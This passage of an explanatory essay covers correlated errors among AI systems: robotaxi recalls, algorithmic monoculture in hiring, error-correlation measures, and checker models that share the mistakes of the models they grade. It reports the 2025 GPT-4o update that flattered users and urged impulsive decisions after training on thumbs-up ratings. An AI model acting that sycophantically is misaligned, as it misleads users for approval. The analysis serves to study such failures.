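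Each request was sensible on its own. On an ordinary day, few traffic lights are dark and staff can answer quickly. During the blackout, many cars sent requests at once, and the staff could not keep up, like the repair crews who could handle only 50 failures a day. Most of the failure was therefore in the support system, though the driving software contributed by sending requests for help it may not have needed. In a test of one car at one light, the request would have seemed harmless.

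The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out, and cars need a connection to reach remote staff. Waymo blamed the number of requests in its statement, so it isn't clear how much the networks contributed. An earthquake could disrupt networks and cause a surge in requests at the same time, just when ambulances and fire engines most need clear roads.

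### One fault in 3,900 cars

Waymo's recalls in 2026 involved its driving software. In June, the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars because they could drive past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. ABC7 San Francisco reported at least 13 such incidents in *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). All of the recalled cars had the weakness, but there was only about one known incident for every 300 cars, because few encountered the conditions that triggered it.

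The incidents were still bunched together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists one in Phoenix on April 11 and five more on April 19. If 13 incidents had each fallen on a random day over seven weeks, the chance of five or more on any single day would be about 1 in 5,000. They probably clustered because the cars met the same closures. April 11 was a Saturday and April 19 a Sunday, and road crews often close freeways at weekends.

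The month before, Waymo had recalled about 3,800 cars after one empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on April 20 during extreme weather. Nobody was hurt. The company reviewed similar situations and concluded that the other cars could do the same on faster roads, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

In both cases, the incident rate for the whole fleet would have been very low, and it would have been accurate for cars on open roads in dry weather. But a flood or a closed freeway exposes every car nearby at the same time. The relevant rate on the day of a large storm is the failure rate on flooded roads, where few cars had been deliberately tested.

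### An update that flattered everyone

Copies of one model can fail together even when they are doing different tasks. On April 25, 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

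An update to the model raised the failure rate across all conversations at once, even though users were asking about things as different as their marriages, their medication and their business plans. The fault was in the model itself, and the support systems delivered the new weights to everyone as intended.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Hägele and colleagues expect that rewarding the wrong thing in this way will produce consistent errors.

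OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. User ratings are a poor measure of sycophancy because many people enjoy being agreed with. The average rating could go up while the advice got worse, and a larger trial with the same ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

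## Monoculture and people rejected by every decision-maker

The robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan affected many people once each, on the same evening. Copies of one model can also fail the same person many times, months apart. Suppose ten employers screen job applicants with copies of the same model, and the model gives one well-qualified applicant a low score. The applicant loses all ten chances, even though each employer makes only one mistake.

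In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term algorithmic monoculture to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widen the term to include models that share components, such as training data. They ask whether monoculture leads to outcome homogenization, where the same people tend to get bad outcomes from every decision-maker.

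We can't answer that question with an expected-harm score. Suppose 100 qualified people each apply to one employer a day for ten days, and the employers wrongly reject 100 of the 1,000 applications.

| Pattern of wrongful rejections | Total | Most on one day | Most for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Everyone rejected on the same day | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| The same ten people rejected every day | 100 | 10 | 10 |

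If each wrongful rejection counts as $1,000 of harm, every pattern scores $100,000. Counting incidents by day would reveal the day on which everyone was rejected, but not the ten people rejected by every employer, because in that pattern the employers still make ten mistakes every day. To find those people, someone would have to track applicants across employers, and no single employer has the records to do that.

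Ten people with no offers are probably worse off in total than 100 people who each have nine offers instead of ten. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), argue that getting one acceptance instead of none usually matters much more than getting two instead of one. In their example, three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. The error rate is 20% whether the companies reject the same two candidates or six different ones, but two candidates get no offers in the first case, while everyone gets at least two offers in the second.

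Bommasani and colleagues defend a similar view using the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that in a just society people can deal with each other as equals. Losing every job opportunity threatens that equality in a way that losing one doesn't. If the serious harm begins only when every decision-maker rejects someone, the most dangerous pattern is for them all to fail on the same people. The same is true of safety checkers when a harmful request gets through only if all of them miss it.

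### A better algorithm and worse hires

Monoculture can also lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool without seeing the candidates' true value. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other evaluator's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

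Suppose three candidates are worth $20,000, $10,000 and nothing to the firm that hires them. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of two types of model that Kleinberg and Raghavan study. The probability of a ranking is proportional to 1/φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and a larger φ means better accuracy. A human evaluator with φ = 2 puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm, with φ = 2.17, does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

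| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | $12,415 | $12,288 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $12,766 | $12,358 |

Each firm gets a better hire on average with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then averages $12,358, $57 less than if both had kept their human evaluators.

The firms lose money because they gave up a second opinion. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, which happens 12.7% of the time, neither firm hires that person. Each human evaluator is less accurate than the algorithm, but two of them leave the best candidate unhired only 11.6% of the time, because one often catches the other's mistake. A test of the algorithm at a single firm would show only an improvement.

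Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will produce this result if two conditions hold. The first condition is that when two independent rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate on each is better on average than the second candidate on the same ranking. The firm that hires second then benefits from an independent ranking, so it will share its rival's algorithm only if the algorithm is sufficiently more accurate than a human. The second condition is that a firm does better when the rival that hires before it is less accurate, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available.

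Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would earn the same by using the algorithm or a human. If both firms use the algorithm, each earns what it would earn by using a human against a rival with the algorithm. By the condition about rivals, this is less than each would earn if both used humans. With a very slightly better algorithm, each firm would strictly prefer to use it, but both would still earn less than if both used humans.

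The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small, and it depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than people. In the example with three candidates, both firms adopt the algorithm and do worse as a result only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, the firms do better sharing the algorithm than using two humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case and, in another with three firms, a drop in average value from 0.552 to 0.551. In a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

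### Measuring who is failed by everyone

To measure outcome homogenization, Bommasani and colleagues compare how often every decision-maker fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

H = P(all k decision-makers fail the same person) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ),

where p₁ to pₖ are their separate failure rates. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, chance alone would lead all three to reject 0.8% of them. If all three in fact reject 4%, H is 5. If they always reject the same people, H is 25, the highest value possible with these rates.

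Dividing by the failure rates keeps inaccurate models from looking homogeneous merely because they fail often. But it also makes H hard to compare between accurate and inaccurate models. For two decision-makers with the same failure rate p and correlation ρ,

H = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p.

At ρ = 0.3, cutting p from 10% to 1% raises H from 3.7 to 30.7, even though the share of people whom both decision-makers fail drops from 3.7% to 0.31%. A regulator who looked only at H would think the situation had become much worse.

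Bommasani and colleagues then tested what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with shared components fail the same people more often. They trained models on loan and census records for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. Some sets of models were trained on the same people's records, and others on separate samples of the same size. Error rates were nearly identical under both approaches, but models trained on the same records were usually more likely to fail the same individuals. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so an audit that compares groups could miss it.

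The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In one experiment, models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the prediction, models trained from scratch on those photographs failed the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a shared foundation model. CLIP had learned from far more images, and Bommasani and colleagues suspect this kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

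Homogenization also depended on how developers adapted the foundation model. It was highest when they left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a final layer. But in the language tests, changing less than 0.1% of the weights reduced homogenization about as much as retraining all of them. The share of weights two models have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail the same people. Copies of one model doing the same task are a simpler case, since they differ only in their inputs, instructions and random choices.

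### Progress that missed the hardest cases

Toups and colleagues looked for the same pattern in nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using test results from 2020 to 2022. In one speech-recognition test, three systems were wrong on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 2.7%. The actual figure was 12.9%, so H was nearly 5. In each of the 11 datasets, the three systems tested failed together more often than they would have by chance.

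When one company improved its system, the people whom every system failed gained little. On average, cases that both rival systems got wrong made up 27% of the errors a company could have corrected, but only about 10% of its improvements. In one test of sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, Amazon cut its error rate by about 2.5 percentage points in a year. Its system corrected 78 cases that both rivals got wrong but began to fail on 78 others, so the number of cases that all three systems got wrong did not change.

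These systems are now several generations old, so the 10% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current models. The pattern also doesn't prove that shared components caused the failures, since some cases may simply be harder. Toups and colleagues could approximate their results by assuming that about a quarter of cases were about 3.5 times as likely to cause an error as the average case. Eckhardt and Lee's programs also failed together because some cases were harder than others. Someone whose voice no product can recognize is excluded whatever the cause, but a company will gain less from switching to a different model if the recording itself is hard to recognize.

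Different people can also make the same mistakes. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on both studies, argued in a talk for MIT's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025) that human mistakes are typically varied, whereas a shared model can reject the same person again and again. But when Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' errors coincided more often than the models' did. Unlike the dermatologists, the models failed together most often on the darkest skin, but even there homogenization was higher among the dermatologists. On these results, replacing the dermatologists with models would reduce homogenization for every skin tone, but probably least for patients with the darkest skin.

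### Job applicants and a single vendor

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games, screened all of them. For each position, it trained a model on how at least 50 current employees played the games. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the rest.

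Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed every screen, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, 42% of applications failed. If each position had independently failed that share of its applicants, about 3% of people with four applications and 1 in 6,000 of those with ten would have failed every screen. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual failure rate in their comparison and also found a clear excess of people who failed everywhere. The figure for ten applications comes from only 522 people, about 21 of whom failed every screen, while the figure for four comes from nearly 36,000.

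Most of this happened without employers using exactly the same model, which was rare. Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so different models scored the same results. In terms of the correlation formula for copies, the models shared the applicant's input even when their weights differed.

Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52, so none was rejected by every employer, but people apply for far fewer jobs than that. In a simulation limited to jobs that similar applicants had sought, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every screen below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

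For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. They found that failures there matched what independent decisions would produce, and they suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive to screening by one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, which gave companies little reason to agree about them. Real applicants differ in ability, and independent employers who judged them well would also reject some of the same people. The data contain no separate measure of ability, so nobody can say how many of the people who failed every screen were rejected by mistake.

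### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people. Raghavan also co-authored the two-firm model. Their argument assumes a fixed number of jobs and candidates. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Someone who comes second at one firm can be hired by the next, because the top candidate has already taken a job elsewhere. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, had already made the same point about jobs and college places.

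Hedden and Raghavan accept that the conclusion fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Different algorithms would then lead to more people being hired, but only because the firms would be creating more jobs. Pymetrics also used a fixed threshold, recommending everyone who scored above 0.5, but employers probably couldn't hire everyone it recommended. The average position had about 2,400 applicants, of whom it recommended around 1,400, and employers rarely have 1,400 openings. More recommendations would have meant more competition for the same jobs, which could have changed who was hired without much changing the number of people hired.

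Hedden and Raghavan consider whether monoculture puts particular groups at greater risk. If one knows nothing about the algorithms, every group is as likely to be left out under monoculture as under a system of many different algorithms. One algorithm could easily be biased against a group, and 90 algorithms are unlikely to share the bias, but people can be rejected by every firm without being near the bottom of any list. If nine firms each have a different first choice and all rank the same tenth person second, that person gets no job.

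With more information, the answer can go either way. If each available algorithm ranks some group last, a shared algorithm will exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but an unlucky mixture still could. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias in one shared algorithm should be easier to find and correct than bias that results from 90 interacting ones.

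An overall pass rate can hide disparities in individual positions. At pymetrics, 52.5% of applications from Black applicants passed, compared with 58.3% of those from White applicants, a gap too small to call for further scrutiny under the US guideline. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that the gap for Black applicants exceeded the guideline in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. A total count of incidents can similarly hide that some people suffer several.

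Another worry is that monoculture leaves the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. A mixture of algorithms can reject the same people just as repeatedly, and will do so more as it becomes more accurate. This is right about algorithms in general, but pymetrics reused the same game results for almost a year, so an applicant who had played badly one evening couldn't improve the score by working hard in the meantime.

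### Creel's argument about chances

Creel thinks people are owed a chance, meaning a score high enough to guarantee that a human will consider them. This case for avoiding monoculture doesn't depend on the number of jobs. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her argument, people whom a shared algorithm screens out everywhere could reasonably object to the whole system if an alternative with only minor drawbacks would exclude fewer people. She proposes that individual firms randomize some of their decisions.

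Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season, and that reaching the human stage is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. If a position had ten openings for the 1,400 recommended applicants in the pymetrics figures, each applicant would have about a 1 in 140 chance of getting the job, or about a 7% chance of getting at least one job over ten such positions. Losing that chance does some harm to someone who needs work, but far less than losing ten jobs, which is how a sum of wrongful rejections might count it.

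They also dispute that fairness requires giving more people a chance. If the fair chances for two candidates were 90% for the stronger and 10% for the weaker, an algorithm that always picks the stronger would be closer to those chances than a coin toss, even though it gives the weaker candidate no chance.

This reply depends on the algorithm being right. If it picks the weaker candidate, each candidate's chance is 90 percentage points away from the fair one, compared with 40 for the coin and 10 when the algorithm picks the stronger candidate. On average, the algorithm comes closer than the coin only if it picks the stronger candidate more than 62.5% of the time. Creel's argument is therefore strongest for people just below a cut-off, where a score of 0.49 instead of 0.51 may be an accident of the training data. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary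 decision is not usually a moral problem, but becomes one when the same algorithm or the same data arbitrarily exclude someone from a broad range of opportunities. Two people with nearly equal claims are then treated very differently everywhere, and a fixed number of jobs doesn't make that fair.

In a related proposal, *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) gives priority to easing severe bottlenecks so that many different people have several opportunities open to them. Opening more routes could help even if every employer kept the same algorithm, provided the routes didn't all begin with that algorithm.

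### Lost information and the ensemble

Hedden and Raghavan think the stronger objection is that monoculture wastes information. In Peng and Garg's model, each employer's score for a candidate is the candidate's true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent, a candidate gets a job when the highest of these scores clears a common cut-off. As the number of employers grows, the chance that only the best candidates are hired approaches 1. A single shared score never improves, however many employers use it. (The result requires very large errors to be rare. If they are common enough, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and hiring by many independent employers becomes no better than picking at random.)

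Successful candidates may still prefer monoculture because, in the same model, anyone who gets one offer gets offers from every firm and can take their favourite job. When firms use different algorithms, people improve their chances by sending more applications, which favours those with the time and money to do so.

Hedden and Raghavan propose addressing the lost information with an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of many. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and found that firms sharing an average of independent scores made the best hires. Firms with separate scores did almost as well, and firms sharing a single algorithm's score did worst. The ensemble did best because it used all the scores in every decision, while a firm acting alone used only its own.

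Monoculture may also reduce learning over time. If a promising candidate does badly in a first job by chance, a shared algorithm may stop recommending that person to anyone, so no employer discovers the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple model of repeated choices between two options, separate groups that each learn from their own experience are more likely to identify the better option in the long run. In hiring, firms can't all employ the same favourite, so they have to try other people too. Separate algorithms still did better than one ordinary shared algorithm in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, but an ensemble earned more than either and learned about as much as the separate ones.

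They accept that a real ensemble may be impractical, because somebody would have to collect every employer's tests and judgements. They expect competition to help, since a firm that finds good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks gains an advantage. A more basic problem is that averaging 100 copies of one model that read the same résumé removes only the random part of their errors, as it did in Hägele and colleagues' tests. An ensemble is also still a single decision-maker. It may reject fewer people by mistake, but every employer will reject the people it wrongly rejects.

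### Loans, posts and diagnoses

Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the claim about exclusion depends mostly on the number of jobs being fixed, and they acknowledge that other decisions are different. For example, every film festival could give its acting prize to the same person, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize.

They treat lending like hiring because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. That may hold during a credit shortage, but in ordinary times a bank that finds more reliable borrowers can often raise more money. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of 100,000 people who would repay. If the lenders use the same model, 5,000 people can't get a loan from any of them, compared with about a dozen if their errors are independent.

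But independent errors are worse when the applicants would not repay. If three lenders each wrongly approve 5% of these applicants, 5% can borrow when the lenders share a model, but 14.3% can find at least one willing lender when the lenders use independent models. The lenders lose more money, and more people take on debts they can't manage. Whether monoculture is worse overall depends on how many applicants of each kind there are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

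Content moderation has no fixed quota either, since removing one person's post doesn't make room for another's. If ten platforms use the same model, a writer it mistakes for a spammer can lose their audience on all ten at once. But if the platforms use independent models that each miss 5% of scams, a scammer who posts the same advertisement on all ten has a 40% chance of getting it past at least one, compared with 5% if the platforms share a model. A shared model is therefore safer when one appearance is enough to do the damage, as with a leaked secret.

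Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine for future work, and their premise is probably least convincing there, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly. If two doctors rely on a model that misses 5% of cancers, a second opinion from the same model on the same scan may add nothing, leaving 500 of every 10,000 patients with cancer untreated. If the doctors' errors were independent, both would miss only 25. The dermatologists' shared mistakes suggest that a second human opinion would help less than this, and treating patients whenever either doctor suspects cancer would also lead to more unnecessary operations. The premise does hold where treatment is scarce. If a hospital has ten donor kidneys for 100 patients, 90 go without, whichever model ranks them.

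## How far different models share their errors

If the second doctor switches to another company's model, the patient benefits only if the two models make different mistakes. Some faults affect only one model, as when the sycophantic update changed GPT-4o but not its competitors' models. But companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so a misconception in that text could appear in all of them.

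### Measuring shared errors

How often two models agree says little about shared errors, because good models agree mostly by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and fail independently, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two independent models that are right half the time match on only 50%. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

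k = (observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance).

If the two 90% models in fact match on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For two equally accurate models, k equals the correlation ρ.

Error consistency counts two models as matching if both miss a question, even if they give different wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CAPA, which counts agreement only when the models give the same answer and accounts for how confident each model is. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions and always fully confident. By chance they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or 41%, of questions. If they agree on 70%, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or 0.49.

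A simpler measure, agreement when both err, is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. With four options, chance would give one third. This measure shows how alike the mistakes are, but not how often both models err on the same question. Two models that each fail on 20% of questions, independently of each other, are both wrong on 4%. If they choose the same wrong answer every time, their agreement when both err is 100%, but ρ is still 0. The measure therefore can't replace ρ in the formulas for total harm.

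The right measure of shared errors depends on how people use the models. If two safety checkers both miss a harmful request, it gets through even if they misread it in different ways. But when a doctor compares two models' diagnoses, different wrong answers at least show that there is a problem.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards and résumé ratings they collected themselves.

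| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Twenty models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. The differences between the models' ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual one makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

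On Helm, two models from the same developer agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different developers. Accuracy mattered much more, with agreement 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, accuracy mattered less than a shared developer or architecture. Agreement was 5 points higher for the same rise in accuracy, 6.6 points higher for a shared developer and 7.6 points higher for a shared architecture.

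Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, stand out on Helm because they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Agreement that close suggests a common origin. If so, a customer who paid for both models could get the same errors from each.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. When each employer could make only one hire, employers did best if they all used the latest models. Those models' ratings were more correlated than those of a random mix of models, but also more accurate.

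Goel and colleagues found a similar link between accuracy and shared errors. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test sets. The rise was steeper for models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar examples for that training.

A different architecture may reduce shared errors more than Goel and colleagues suggest. They compared two Falcon3 models with instruction-following models from Meta and Mistral. CAPA, their measure of similarity, was about 0.17 for the Falcon3 model with the standard architecture and about 0.06 for Falcon3 Mamba, which has an unusual one. They doubt that changing architecture is enough to make models diverse, and they may be right, but in this small test it cut the similarity by more than half.

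Shared errors also weaken one model's checks on another, because a judge that would make the same mistake as the model it is grading will accept that mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models act as judges, and each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Models can fail together simply because some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, allowing for each question's difficulty. The excess correlation shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs. This seems to seriously weaken the earlier findings, which Nikhil Garg also helped produce.

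However, this method estimates a question's difficulty only from how the models themselves did. If every model has learned the same misconception, the method classifies the question as hard and the shared error disappears from the results. Jo and colleagues illustrate this problem using OpenAI's models, which looked independent when analysed alone but correlated when the comparison included other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough description of the questions can explain away any pattern of joint failure. On Hugging Face, the models still clustered by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

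Two models may fail together because an input is hard or because they learned the same mistake. The reason makes little difference to an estimate of total harm, but it matters more to a company deciding whether to pay for a second model.

Faulty answer keys are a bigger problem for the claim that better models share more errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question whose official answer was B, although all four models tested chose D. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and two models' real mistakes are random and independent. If each model knows 60% of the answers, they will agree on 36% of the questions that both appear to miss. If each knows 95%, they will agree on 89%, because most of those apparent errors are correct answers. Agreement would then rise steeply with accuracy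 even though the models' real mistakes were independent.

Nobody has measured how much of the trend this explains. It should matter less in Goel and colleagues' data, because they chose tests on which the best models still made many real mistakes. Quirks of the test format can also look like shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model.

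*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 60% chance are wrong by the same amount if it doesn't happen.

### A second model or a second copy

The most direct comparison is in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). Chen put the same questions repeatedly to one strong model and also to six models of roughly similar accuracy. Errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated runs of the one model and at 0.42 between different models.

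Suppose two safety checkers each miss 5% of harmful requests. If they are copies of one model, with a correlation of 0.80, about 4% of harmful requests get past both. If they are different models, with a correlation of 0.42, 2.2% do, and if their errors were independent, 0.25% would. Replacing the second copy with a different model prevents nearly half of the joint misses, but leaves about nine times as many as there would be with independent errors. The benefit could be smaller for other models, since other studies estimated a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 between copies of one model.

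Choosing the second model from another company seems to reduce shared errors only slightly. In a wider comparison of 15 models, Chen found that errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families on a mix of easier tests. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Patel and colleagues' voting system relies partly on their estimate of 0.08 between families, which looks very low by comparison.

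A clear fall in correlation may barely change how often two models err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models to judge simple claims, such as whether 61 is larger than 72, and used small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

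How often two models err together depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors, so a second model's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence. Across all the pairs Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company choosing a model as a checker would probably do better to look for accuracy first and a different model family second.

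Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The true excess may be smaller, because problems that all 67 models failed are more likely than most to have a wrong answer key or to be marked wrongly by the automatic grader.

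Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of failure. Chen put 79 science questions to the same models with and without answer options. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, there were ten questions that no model got right. When dozens of models choose among four options, one of them will often be right by luck, but tasks such as diagnosing a patient's illness don't come with a short list of answers to choose from.

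### Products built on one foundation model

Insurers may cover many products that developers built by fine-tuning the same foundation model, which means training it further for a particular task. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, fine-tuned eight image models on four sets of pictures and eight language models on four sets of texts (*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, 2025). A foundation model that made few errors on one task tended to make few on the others. For example, VGG16 and VGG19 did better than ResNet50 and ResNet101 on all four sets of pictures. The pattern was weaker for sorting news by topic than for judging the mood of a text.

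Li and colleagues conclude that errors in foundation models carry over to the products built on them. But they compared average error rates on different tasks, and each correlation used only eight foundation models. Two products can both have high error rates and still fail on different days, so this experiment tests the component-sharing hypothesis less directly than following the same person through several systems would. The result still gives insurers a reason for caution, because an insurer that overestimates the quality of one foundation model may charge too little for every product built on it, even if the products never fail together.

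### Predicting shared errors from unrelated text

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify models that will fail together without giving them a graded test. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how differently the models construct text, using an ordinary file compressor. A compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns in it, so two texts with similar patterns compress better together than apart. If C is the compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

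[C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes, the distance between them is 0.4 when they compress together to 1,400 bytes and 1 when they compress together to 2,000. Length and the mix of characters also affect the distance, so Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that could be predicted from the scrambled ones. They call the remainder "inferred generative-process diversity", although it measures patterns in the text and not the computation inside the models.

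Tieman and Markou then tested the models on ten benchmarks unrelated to the prompts. On all ten, pairs with more of this diversity shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for accuracy and for how similar their open-ended answers were in meaning. The average correlation between diversity and shared wrong answers was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Once they held this diversity fixed, differences in meaning between the open-ended answers did not predict fewer shared errors. Models that express different ideas may therefore still get the same questions wrong.

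The effect is modest. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. It weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 when Tieman and Markou used better measures of meaning, and it also weakened with some other compressors.

Even so, the measure helped with voting. Among about 500,000 possible groups of five models, the 200 most diverse gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more right answers (72.4 compared with 71.6). A company could calculate the measure before it had any record of failures, but so far the evidence covers only exam questions with fixed answers, not agents that take actions.

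### AI traders and misleading news

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied models' actions instead of their exam answers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. Each model responded to each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its trades.

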